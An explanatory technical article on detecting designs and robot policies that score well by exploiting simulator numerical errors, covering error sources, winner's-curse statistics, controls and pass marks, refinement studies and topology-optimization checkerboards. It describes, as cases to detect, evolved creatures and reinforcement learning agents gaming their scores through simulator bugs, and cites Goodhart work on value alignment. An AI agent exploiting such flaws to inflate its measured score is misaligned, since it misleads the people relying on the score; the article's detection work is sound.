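# Re-testing simulated designs and policies in other simulators to detect exploited numerical errors

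## How a design can score well by exploiting simulator error

Engineers use computer simulation to judge designs before building them. A simulator computes how a robot would walk, how air would flow over a wing or how tightly a molecule would bind to a protein, and returns a performance score. A run usually costs far less than a physical trial, so a second program, the optimizer, can call the simulator thousands or millions of times and keep whatever scores best. Some optimizers are evolutionary algorithms, which copy and mutate the best candidates. Others use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy (a rule that maps a robot's sensor readings to motor commands) by trial and error.

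Every simulator has errors, and errors that inflate a candidate's score can make it beat candidates that are better in reality. An exploit is a design or policy that the search selected because simulator error raised its score. The usual test for an exploit is a re-check, which means running the finished design or policy in a checking simulator to see whether its advantage remains. The checking simulator differs from the source simulator, whose score the search optimized, in step size, other settings, engine or physics. Which of these to change depends on where the error comes from.

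### What a simulator computes at each step

A physics engine moves simulated bodies forward in small time steps. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of an engine common in robotics research, sets out the sequence. From the joint angles, the engine works out where every body is. It looks for pairs of bodies that touch or overlap, adds up motor forces, gravity and damping, solves for the contact forces, and obtains the accelerations from the equations of motion. An integrator then advances the state by the time step h. In the simplest scheme, the explicit Euler method, the two updates are:

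new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × old velocity

The simulator's integration method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step. With 4-millisecond steps, ten seconds of simulated walking take 2,500 steps, and each starts from a state that contains the errors of the previous one.

Contact is the hard part to simulate because the engine must determine, for all touching pairs at once, whether the surfaces separate, stick or slide. Solving the strict formulation with friction takes so much computation in the worst case that engines solve altered versions of it, usually by repeated approximation that stops after a set number of rounds. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey of these alterations, found that some common ones severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. Engines simplify shapes too. MuJoCo's collision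 detection replaces a mesh with its convex hull, so a simulated cup has no hollow unless the user assembles it from convex pieces.

Solvers for fluids and structures divide space into mesh cells and time into steps, and they iterate until the equations balance to within a tolerance. Programs for molecules and materials often compute an energy from the positions of the atoms, and the search looks for low-energy arrangements.

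### Three cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts, includes the best-known exploits. The organizers chose what they called "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that exploits happen but not how often.

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and controllers could both mutate. When he selected for swimming, his simulator used a simple Euler integrator, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors during fast motion. The winning creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, and the resulting errors added energy that their muscles had not supplied, so they swam at unrealistic speeds. When he selected for jumping, evolution exploited a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if two corners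 of its own body met in a certain way. After Sims fixed such faults, evolution produced many swimmers and walkers that did not violate physical laws.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by adjusting its time step. It used a larger step for bodies with few cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a handful of cells. At the larger step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed the cells back out, and the energy from this correction made the robots vibrate across the floor. The search could reduce the simulator's accuracy by shrinking the robots, because body size was both a design variable and the input to the step-size rule.

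In 1997 Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which was suspicious for a hard problem. The evolved controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero, and the scoring function scored zero force as a very gentle landing.

### Four errors in one score

These cases involve different faults, and a re-check that exposes one may leave another untouched. It helps to write the score of a design as a sum:

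score = true performance + model-form error + input error + discretization error + solver error

The gap between a design's simulated and real performance is exactly the sum of four errors if each is measured from where the previous one ends. Model-form error is the difference between the real system and the exact solution of the chosen equations. Input error is the further change caused by giving the simulator a wrong geometry, structure, parameter or data table. Discretization error is the change caused by replacing the continuous equations with finite time steps and mesh cells. Solver error is the difference between the exact solution of that discrete problem and the number the program prints. Each error depends on the design and is positive when it makes the design look better.

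Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, use a coarser classification from an engineering standard, which separates input, modelling and numerical error. They divide numerical error into discretization, iterative and round-off components, and add a statistical component for unsteady flows, where the result is an average over a finite run. *A Surrogate-Assisted Uncertainty-Aware Bayesian Validation Framework* (2021) also counts programming mistakes as a source of error. The single term "solver error" covers unfinished iteration, round-off and bugs.

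Sims's swimmers exploited discretization error, and Feldt's aircraft exploited solver error. Lehman and colleagues describe a case of model-form error, in which William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, but the search returned very low energies with every atom at the same point. The fault lay in the equations, so a flawless solver would have returned the same energies. The robot benchmark that Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* contains input error, because objects in some scenes start the episode already embedded in the surface that supports them.

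What counts as model-form error depends on the real system. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, 2026) lists lift-off, in which a body rises slightly when it should only slide, among the artifacts that simplified contact equations introduce. MuJoCo's engine uses equations of this family, and its developers accept that sliding in it requires some upward motion. They argue, however, that real materials deform, and that an object pressed into a soft surface would rise a little when pushed sideways. Lift-off can therefore be an error for a steel block on a steel plate but realistic for a rubber foot.

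### Why search finds large favourable errors

The optimizer receives only the total score, so it cannot distinguish performance from simulator error and pursues both alike. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning agent as an optimizer over the simulator that may find a bug faster than a human does.

Selection alone can produce the effect. Suppose that a set of designs are all equally good, and that the simulator's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. A design picked at random has an expected error of zero, but the best-scoring of 10 designs has an expected error of about 1.5 points, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9, even though the simulator is equally accurate in every case. If the designs also differ in quality, and quality follows a bell curve and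 is independent of error, then the share of the winner's lead over the average design that comes from error is, on average, the variance of the error divided by the sum of the two variances. Error accounts for a tenth of the lead if its standard deviation is a third of that of true quality, and for half if the two standard deviations are equal.

Errors in real simulators are easier to exploit than a bell curve would suggest, because they tend to be small under ordinary conditions and enormous in a few unusual cases, such as when two block corners meet or a number overflows. An error of that size can outweigh any real improvement. The search also reaches these cases gradually, because a mutation that gains a little from an error survives and becomes the starting point for one that gains more.

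Search also moves candidates away from the conditions in which the simulator was tested. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measured this effect in neural networks that predict a walking robot's motion. The 10,000 rows of data used to rebuild these simulators contained no falls. Policies trained inside them had a predicted fall in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes run in physics. The failed policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original authors' policy. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem, because the rebuilt simulators were accurate on held-out recordings. A surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to the outputs of a slower simulator, can fail in the same way wherever its training data are sparse.

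*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends running simple scripted policies before training, including one that does nothing and one known to be bad, and looking for impossible results. This takes little effort and catches bugs that almost any behaviour triggers, but it would probably have missed the corner collision in Sims's jumping experiment.

### What does not count as an exploit

A numerical artifact is simulated behaviour that comes from the computation and not from the modelled equations. Many artifacts only lower a policy's score. Zhou and colleagues traced episodes in which a robot policy placed a can correctly in a basket and the can then flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, uses a fixed threshold in its distance calculation that fails on the small pieces of a thin wall. The engine calculated an overlap of about two centimetres where the can and the wall did not touch, then removed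 the whole overlap in a single step. In one episode the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. On five container tasks, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained such an event, and the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. Nineteen of the policy's successes also contained one, and on the basket task a thrown can may land back inside. Such a success is luck unless training favoured the behaviour that causes it. If a task rewarded throwing distance, a policy could score well by triggering the same fault.

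A design can also score well without any simulator error, by exploiting a loophole in the objective. When Sims rewarded average speed over the ground, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. The physics was sound but the score measured the wrong thing, so re-testing the creatures in a perfect simulator would have confirmed the result. Sims changed the test to let each creature settle before measuring its motion.

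*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the digital-evolution collection, also distinguishes flawed objectives from weaknesses in the environment, but it classifies some borderline cases by how the researchers repaired them. A more useful test for judging a result is whether the score would survive in a perfect simulator. In the paper's hide-and-seek example, a game built on MuJoCo, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over walls, because the game let agents apply a force to themselves with their feet off the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the arena wall at its corners. Both behaviours would disappear in a perfect simulator, so both are exploits by this test. Only the hiders relied on a fault in the contact computation. The surfing force was part of the equations the designers had set up, so reducing the time step would not remove it.

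Simulation errors can be large even when no design exploits them. Pereira and colleagues collected published simulations of flow past a circular cylinder under one standard condition and found drag coefficients from 0.6 to 1.8, with no optimizer involved. If the error is about the same for every candidate, the ranking holds. The error does harm when it differs between the winner and its rivals, so a re-check needs to run the optimized design alongside a control design that nobody optimized against the source simulator.

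Strange behaviour is also weak evidence of an exploited error. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved program for routing signals that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they ran the program on every possible input. It handled them all correctly by legitimately using the order in which the system evaluated its rules.

### Verification, validation and the four re-checks

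Computational engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". In AIAA's *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), verification compares a simulation only with its conceptual model, while validation compares it with the real world. Verification therefore covers discretization and solver error, and validation covers model-form error. Input error fits neither description well, because one can solve the right equations correctly for the wrong object.

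In a tutorial hosted by NASA, the NPARC Alliance distinguishes verifying a code (finding and removing its mistakes) from verifying a calculation (estimating the error of one particular run). Developers verify a code on standard test problems, but an optimized design may operate far from all of them, so even with a well-verified code, someone still has to verify the calculation for the winning design. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that a model used for design needs accurate predictions only along the optimizer's path. However, nobody knows that path until the search has run.

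Four re-checks are in common use:

- Running the result again with smaller time steps or a finer mesh changes the discretization error and leaves the equations and the inputs alone.
- Changing a physical parameter, such as mass or friction, varies the input error, and changing a single solver setting varies the solver error.
- Running a policy in a second physics engine changes the solver error, the discretization error and part of the model-form error together, while a wrong robot description carries over unless somebody corrects it.
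- Re-scoring with a solver of higher fidelity, one that represents the quantity of interest more closely, mainly changes the model-form error, though such a solver often brings its own mesh and numerical method as well.

The narrow changes are better for diagnosis. If the swimmers slow down when only the time step is reduced, they were gaining speed from error caused by the larger step. Testing in a second engine can catch more kinds of fault, but a policy's failure there does not by itself show which difference between the engines caused it, or even which engine was wrong.

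## Setting controls and a pass mark before the re-check

An optimized design usually scores lower in a checking simulator than in the source simulator, even when neither has a bug, because selection favours designs that the source simulator scores too high. A lower score in the re-check is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how much selection alone would lower it.

### How far a winner falls without a bug

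Suppose that a search scores N independent candidates. Their true quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The source simulator adds an independent normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). If m is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, then:

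winner's expected score = m × √(1 + s²)

As in the earlier bell-curve example, the winner's lead divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances, so quality makes up a share 1/(1 + s²) of it on average. This gives:

winner's expected true quality = m / √(1 + s²)

expected fall = m × s² / √(1 + s²)

For N = 1,000, the approximation m ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives m as about 3.24. With s = 0.5, on average the winner scores 3.62 and is truly worth 2.90, so a perfect checking simulator would show a fall of 0.72.

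Individual results scatter widely around that average. If the checking simulator has an independent error of the same size, its scores for designs that scored 3.62 in the source simulator have a standard deviation of 0.67. Among winning designs that don't exploit a numerical error, one may lose two points in the re-check and another may gain half a point.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested an equivalent formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. The error there comes from which questions happen to be in the set. Across nine settings, the share of the best rewrite's measured advantage that remained on other questions differed from the normal model's prediction by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the advantage remained, so a winner can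 lose more than half its lead even when the scoring is correct.

The formula fits one round of selection better than a long search that derives new candidates from earlier winners. For rewrites that the loops accepted in the first round using 16 questions, Hu and Tang observed an average overstatement of 9.1 percentage points, compared with the 9.0 their model predicted. For rewrites that replaced an already selected version, they observed 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7.

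### How much of the fall a second simulator shows

The checking simulator has errors too, and they may resemble those of the source simulator. Let its error have the same standard deviation s, and let r be the correlation between the two simulators' errors on the same design. If the source simulator overrates a design by some amount, the checking simulator overrates it by r times that amount on average. The re-check then shows only part of the inflation:

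visible fall = (1 − r) × m × s² / √(1 + s²)

For the winner in the example, whose true quality averages 2.90 in every row:

| Error correlation r | Source score | Checking score | Visible fall | Checking score ÷ source score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 3.26 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 0 | 1.00 |

At r = 0.8, the re-check shows only 0.14 of the 0.72, so the design looks almost fully confirmed even though a fifth of its source score is error.

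If the checking simulator's error has a different standard deviation, t, the factor (1 − r) becomes (1 − r × t/s). If r is still 0.8, a checking simulator with half the source simulator's error standard deviation would reveal 60% of the inflation. One with twice that standard deviation would, on average, score the winner higher than the source simulator did.

Re-checking the winner is not enough to estimate r, because a small drop in its score could mean that both simulators are accurate or that they share an error. Running ordinary designs in both simulators is not enough either, because the two scores for each design also agree when both simulators measure real quality. Estimating r requires measurements of the real system or a calculation with much smaller error. The section "Which exploits survive, and what a pass is worth" explains where shared errors come from.

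### When the error is a rare, large bug

These formulas assume that quality and error are both normally distributed and that error does not depend on quality. Rare, large bugs, like the colliding block corners in Sims's jumping experiment, make the error distribution non-normal.

Suppose that each candidate in the example also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a bug worth 10 points. At least one candidate triggers it in 63% of searches, and the winner is then almost always a candidate that did. This winner scores about 10 but is typically worth little more than an average design, so its score falls by about 10 points in a checking simulator without the bug. In the other 37% of searches, the expected fall is still 0.72. Across all candidates, the bug raises the standard deviation of the error only from 0.50 to 0.59. Anyone who measured 0.59 and applied the formula would predict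 a fall of about one point, which is wrong for both kinds of search.

Theorists study the extreme version as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail (extreme values are much more common), selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields candidates no better than average. If the error is normally distributed, the winner's true quality keeps rising with N, but slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that under a power-law error the score can become negatively correlated with quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the outcome also depends on how error varies with quality, and gives a case in which poor candidates tend to have larger errors and the highest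 scores go with the lowest quality.

A bug with a large effect is therefore easy to detect if the checking simulator lacks it, but an exploit worth half a point can't be distinguished from the ordinary scatter. A correlation estimated on ordinary designs is also little evidence of whether two simulators share a bug that none of those designs triggers. Two engines can agree closely on normal walking when only one has the collision fault, or disagree on normal walking when both have it.

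### The optimizer's curse and the simulation optimization bias

Decision analysts described the expected fall long before robot researchers did. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not assume normally distributed errors. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most as high. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

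The effect weakens as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2006) reported an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations for this case, but their 2007 correction raised it to 0.54 after they found a mistake in their simulation model.

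They also point out that the disappointment shrinks when the errors of different options are positively correlated. That correlation is separate from r, which compares two simulators' errors on one design.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, brought a related idea to robot policies. Their simulator has uncertain parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and training uses a random sample of n parameter settings. A policy can fit the peculiarities of that sample. They define the simulation optimization bias as:

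bias = expected value of the best average return on n sampled settings − best expected return over all settings

The simulation optimization bias is never negative, and it differs slightly from the fall that a re-check measures. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between an estimate's distance from the chosen option's true value and its distance from the best option's true value. In the worked example, the winner scores 0.72 above its own true quality but only 0.38 above the best candidate's true quality, which averages 3.24. A re-check of a frozen design concerns the 0.72 gap, while the simulation optimization bias corresponds to the 0.38 gap.

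Nobody can compute the bias directly, because the best possible policy is unknown. The training algorithm of Muratore and colleagues, called SPOTA, estimates an upper limit by comparing policies:

1. Draw a set of parameter settings and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several fresh sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and the reference in each of the reference's settings, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record the reference's lead.
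4. Where the candidate does better, try the other reference policies in that setting, and record a lead of zero if none beats it.
5. Resample the recorded leads many times (a method called the bootstrap) to get an upper confidence limit on their average.
6. Accept the candidate if this limit is no higher than a threshold fixed beforehand. Otherwise start again with more settings.

If the reference policies are the best possible for their settings, the average lead equals the bias plus the candidate's shortfall from the true optimum, so it is at least as large as the bias. Reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find such policies, and weak references make the estimate too low.

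Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single parameter setting had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but two trials with the ball and every trial with the pole. Most policies trained on randomized settings worked, including policies from EPOpt, which randomizes the settings without estimating the bias. The hardware results therefore support randomization more than they support estimating the bias.

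SPOTA also assumes that the real machine falls within the range of settings the simulator can represent. Its simulated variants all use the same equations and integration code, so a fault in either affects both the candidate and the references. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows how badly fresh samples can mislead when the model is wrong. In its theoretical example, the analyst uses one part of the data to choose a treatment and another to evaluate it. The chosen treatment's estimated outcome is still comparable to the best achievable outcome, but its real outcome is zero.

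### Freezing the design and choosing controls

Testers should save the exact design or policy, the simulator version, the settings and the source score before running the checking simulator. If they retune the design after seeing the checking score, the checking simulator becomes part of the search and its scores are subject to the same selection effect. Running 20 finished policies in the checking simulator and reporting the best one has the same effect on a smaller scale. The section "Using the second simulator during the search" covers searches that deliberately include the checking simulator.

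The next step is to score the frozen design again in the source simulator, using random seeds that the search never used. A seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting position and the sensor noise. The original score may be partly due to lucky seeds, and this step removes that luck before the comparison between simulators. Hu and Tang tested a similar step by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. The average bias in the reported gain disappeared, and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still as large as a typical gain, so a small fresh sample corrects the bias on average but leaves individual estimates imprecise.

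Then choose the control designs to run beside the winner. Different controls answer different questions:

- The design from which the search started shows how much of the claimed improvement remains.
- A random sample from the first generation, taken before any selection, shows how ordinary scores change between the two simulators.
- A conventional design that operates under similar conditions shows whether the checking simulator lowers all designs of that kind. For a fast running gait, this would be a hand-built gait of similar speed.

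Controls that match the design or policy in speed, load or size matter because simulator error often depends on these properties. If a fast gait slows down in the second engine and a slow control does not, the cause may be an exploit or a difference in how the engines simulate fast motion.

The control should not have been tuned in the checking simulator either. A control tuned there benefits from that simulator's errors, which shrinks the winning design's lead and can make a legitimate design look like an exploit.

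### Seeds, metric and pass mark

Running the winner and the controls with the same list of seeds gives them the same starting states and noise. Muratore and colleagues did this when they varied one parameter at a time, with 360 runs per setting and the same starting states for every policy. More runs reduce random scatter but not simulator error, so a thousand runs of a policy that exploits a bug will give a precise but wrong average score.

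It is also worth repeating the whole search with new seeds if the budget allows. In the rare-bug example, more than a third of searches would never have encountered the bug, so one clean winner does not show that the next search will also produce one.

Testers should write down the metric before the first checking run, including how long the run lasts and how crashed simulations are treated. Someone who decides afterwards whether a crash counts as a zero or as missing data can often choose the verdict. Hu and Tang's own experiments show the value of planning. Their exploratory runs suggested that selecting on 16 questions left accuracy on a banking task lower than at the start. They then fixed their hypotheses in a dated plan and ran eight new seeds. Accuracy fell in four of the eight, and the average loss was 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.7.

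The measure for the pass mark is the retained gain:

retained gain = (winner − control in the checking simulator) / (winner − control in the source simulator)

A pass mark of 1 would fail most honest winners. In the worked example, with the average candidate as the control, the expected retained gain is 0.80 when the two simulators' errors are independent. The general formula is (1 + r × s²)/(1 + s²), which gives the last column of the table. It doesn't depend on N, which helps because a long search rarely has a clear number of independent candidates.

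The sample of ordinary designs gives this expected value without separate estimates of r and s. The slope of a straight line fitted to their checking scores against their source scores estimates the retained gain of a winner without a bug, and the scatter indicates how far a single design may fall from the line. The line has to extend well beyond the sampled designs to reach the winner's source score, so the sample should include the best available candidates that nobody selected by score.

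One workable rule is to set the pass mark two standard deviations of this scatter below the line. In the example with independent errors, the line predicts a checking score of 2.90 and the pass mark is 1.56, a retained gain of 0.43. About 2% of winners that exploit no bug would fail. The rule can miss moderate exploits. If a bug absent from the checking simulator adds two points to such a winner's source score, that score becomes 5.62 and the pass mark rises to 3.16, while the checking score still averages 2.90. The re-check would catch the exploit only about two times in three, even though the bug accounts for more than a third of the source score.

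The pass mark tests whether a design's performance falls abnormally in the re-check. The design's remaining lead over the control determines whether it is worth building. That lead needs a separate threshold, because a design can fail the first test and still be the best one available.

### Reporting the result

Retained gain is more informative than the raw fall because it cancels any change that shifts every design's score by the same amount. If the second engine takes 0.3 metres per second off every robot, the winner's score falls but its lead stays the same. Retained gain does not cancel proportional changes. If a winner walks at 2.0 metres per second in the source simulator and a control at 1.0, and the second engine slows both by 20%, their speeds fall to 1.6 and 0.8. The winner's raw fall is 0.4 metres per second and the retained gain is 0.8, even though the winner is still twice as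 fast as the control. A report should therefore give all four scores and their spread over seeds beside the ratio. If the winner's lead in the source simulator is small compared with that spread, the ratio is too unstable to use.

It is also normal for a winner to drop from first to third among the leading candidates. In the worked example, the first and second of 1,000 candidates score only about a third of a point apart, and with independent errors the runner-up overtakes the winner in about 40% of re-checks. A winner that had not exploited an error would fall to the level of an average control only if its checking score were more than four standard deviations below the expected value. A large error in one of the two simulators is a far more likely explanation for such a fall than selection.

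## Re-running with smaller time steps and finer meshes

Refinement is usually the easiest re-check, because the tester changes only the time step or the mesh. Discretization error normally shrinks as steps and cells get smaller, so any lead a design or policy gains from that error shrinks too. Three runs are often enough to estimate how much of the lead would remain with infinitely small steps.

### How a large time step adds energy

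The simplest test case is a weight on a frictionless spring. Its energy should stay constant, so any change comes from the computation. Let x be the displacement, v the velocity and ω the angular frequency in radians per second, which makes the acceleration −ω²x. The explicit Euler updates are:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy per unit mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). After one step it becomes:

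new E = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²]

Multiplying out the squares produces the cross terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, which cancel. What remains is:

new E = (1 + ω²h²) × E

Every step therefore adds energy, wherever the weight is in its swing. Over one simulated second the gains are:

| ω (radians per second) | h (seconds) | Steps | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 170% |
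| 10 | 0.001 | 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1% |

Over a time T, the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(ω²hT). Making the frequency ω ten times higher multiplies the exponent by 100, while making the step h ten times smaller only divides it by 10. This is why the swimmers that Lehman and colleagues describe gained so much from twitching small body parts. In a simulator of that kind, cutting the step to a tenth should greatly reduce a twitching creature's speed but hardly affect one that swims with slow strokes.

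Other integrators make different errors. The implicit Euler method uses the velocity and acceleration at the end of the step, which divides the oscillator's energy by 1 + ω²h² at every step. Large steps therefore damp fast motion, so a controller that would shake a real robot can look stable. Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. The oscillator's energy then fluctuates without growing, as long as ωh is below 2. Refinement can expose errors that add or remove energy, so the tester doesn't need to know beforehand which kind the integrator makes.

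### Estimating the score at zero step size

Two runs show only that a score changed. A third shows whether the changes are shrinking at a regular rate. For small enough steps or cells, many simulations follow the pattern:

score = limit + C × h^p

Here h is the step or cell size, C is a constant for the design, and p is the order of accuracy. Halving h halves the error of a first-order method and quarters the error of a second-order one. A method has a formal order in theory, but boundary conditions, uneven meshes and shock waves often lower it, so testers calculate an observed order from their own runs. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the scores on the fine, medium and coarse meshes, and let r be the ratio between successive cell sizes:

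p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

limit ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (r^p − 1)

Engineers call the second formula Richardson extrapolation, after L. F. Richardson, who published the method in 1910 in a paper on the stresses in a masonry dam. The extrapolated limit is itself an estimate, so it needs an error band. Roache proposed one in 1994, the grid convergence index (GCI), in *Perspective*:

GCI = F × |(f₁ − f₂) / f₁| / (r^p − 1)

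F is a safety factor. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* recommends 3 for two meshes and 1.25 for three or more. The factor is larger for two meshes partly because the tester has to assume the order p. Roache wanted to express every study as if someone had halved the cell size with a second-order method. In that case r^p − 1 is 3, which cancels the two-mesh safety factor, so the index equals the plain percentage difference between the two scores. For any other ratio or order, the plain difference is a poor guide because a tester can make it arbitrarily small by choosing two meshes that barely differ.

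In the Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy*, Celik, Ghia, Roache and Freitas turn these formulas into a procedure:

1. Let the solver's iterations converge first. The residuals, which measure how far the equations are from balancing, should fall by at least three orders of magnitude, and the remaining iteration error should be at most a tenth of the estimated discretization error.
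2. Choose three meshes whose cell sizes differ by a factor of more than 1.3, and refine them in the same way everywhere.
3. Calculate the observed order, the extrapolated value and the GCI for the quantity on which the conclusion rests.
4. Report all of them, with the scores.

The factor of 1.3 refers to cell size. In three dimensions, doubling the number of cells reduces their size by a factor of only 1.26, which falls short of the requirement. In the procedure's example, the calculated distance at which flow rejoins the wall behind a step was 5.863, 5.972 and 6.063 step heights on two-dimensional meshes of 4,500, 8,000 and 18,000 cells. The observed order p was 1.53, the extrapolated distance 6.17 and the GCI 2.2%. Because the two size ratios differ (1.33 and 1.5), the formula for p contains an extra term and the tester has to solve it by repeated substitution.

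These estimates hold only in the asymptotic range, where the cells are small enough for the term C × h^p to dominate the error. The NPARC Alliance tutorial checks this by dividing the GCI of the two coarser meshes by r^p times the GCI of the two finer ones, and takes a result near 1 as confirmation. Its example gives 1.002. However, if p comes from the same three runs, this quotient always equals f₁/f₂, so the check passes whenever the scores from the two finest meshes are close. Comparing the observed order with the formal order is more informative, and testing the formula's prediction against a fourth run is better still. The asymptotic range can also be hard to reach. Lockard, of NASA, cites a 1998 review which found that steady-flow solutions often need errors as small as 0.1% before the expected order appears.

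### A worked comparison with a control

Suppose that a search used the coarse mesh below, and that the tester halves the cell size twice for both the optimized design and a control:

| Mesh | Optimized design | Control | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (used in the search) | 112 | 100 | 12 |
| Medium | 104 | 97 | 7 |
| Fine | 101 | 96 | 5 |
| Extrapolated limit | 99.2 | 95.5 | 3.7 |

For the optimized design, the successive changes are 8 and 3. Their ratio, 2.67, equals r^p, so p is 1.42 and the limit is 101 − 3/1.67 = 99.2. For the control, the changes are 3 and 1, so p is 1.58 and the limit is 96 − 1/2 = 95.5. The coarse-mesh scores were too high by 12.8 points for the optimized design and 4.5 for the control. Discretization error therefore accounts for 8.3 points of the 12-point lead, and the retained gain is 0.31.

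The GCI is 2.2% (about 2.3 points) for the optimized design and 0.65% (about 0.6 points) for the control. Even if both errors were at the unfavourable ends of their bands, the optimized design would lead by about 2 points on the fine mesh. It is probably better than the control, but by a much smaller margin than in the search. A fourth mesh would test this conclusion, because the formula predicts that the optimized design would score 99.9 on it and the control 95.7.

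Stopping after the medium mesh would not have shown whether the optimized design's lead was real. With an assumed order of convergence of 2 and the safety factor of 3, the design's limit is 101.3 plus or minus 8 points, and that uncertainty is larger than the estimated lead of 5.3 points.

A refinement study should have a stricter pass mark than a re-test in a second engine or a higher-fidelity solver, because the refined run has the same model-form and input errors as the source simulator. Unless the source mesh was very coarse, a winning design or policy that exploits no discretization error should keep nearly all of its lead.

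The available computing power limits how far a tester can refine a simulation. Halving the time step and the cell size in all three dimensions takes about 16 times the computation, and halving them again takes about 256 times the original amount. If that is too much, the tester can use one mesh finer than the search used and one coarser, though the coarsest may fall outside the asymptotic range. Refining only the mesh does not remove the error from the time step, so an unsteady simulation needs both refinements. According to the NPARC Alliance tutorial, testers can refine each direction separately, calculate an index for each, and add the indices.

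### Checkerboards in topology optimization

Topology optimization decides where to place a limited amount of material. The program divides the available space into cells called finite elements, gives each a density between empty and solid, and typically searches for the layout that deflects least under a load. Simple versions of the method often produce areas where solid and empty elements alternate in a checkerboard pattern. *Lagrangian-Eulerian Multi-Density Topology Optimization with the Material Point Method* (2020) describes such layouts as mathematically optimal but meaningless in reality. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) attributes the checkerboards to poor modelling of stiffness, citing a 1995 comparison in which Díaz and Sigmund found them artificially stiff. Engineers had once taken them for a kind of ideal microstructure.

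The fault arises because the common four-node element stores displacements only at its corners and interpolates between them, so its edges stay straight. If real solid squares touched only at their corners, all the force would pass through those points and severely deform the material beside them. A four-node element can't represent this local deformation, so it spreads the strain over the whole square.

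When a large checkerboard is stretched evenly, the two solid squares that meet corner to corner at each node exert equal and opposite forces on it. Every node is therefore already in balance, and the calculation finds no further deformation. It wrongly gives the checkerboard exactly half the stiffness of solid material, which is the theoretical maximum for any arrangement that is half solid and half empty.

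The search strongly favors designs that exploit this error, because many programs penalize intermediate densities by making stiffness proportional to density raised to a power. With a power of 3, a uniform area at half density has an eighth of the solid stiffness. A checkerboard with the same amount of material scores four times as high.

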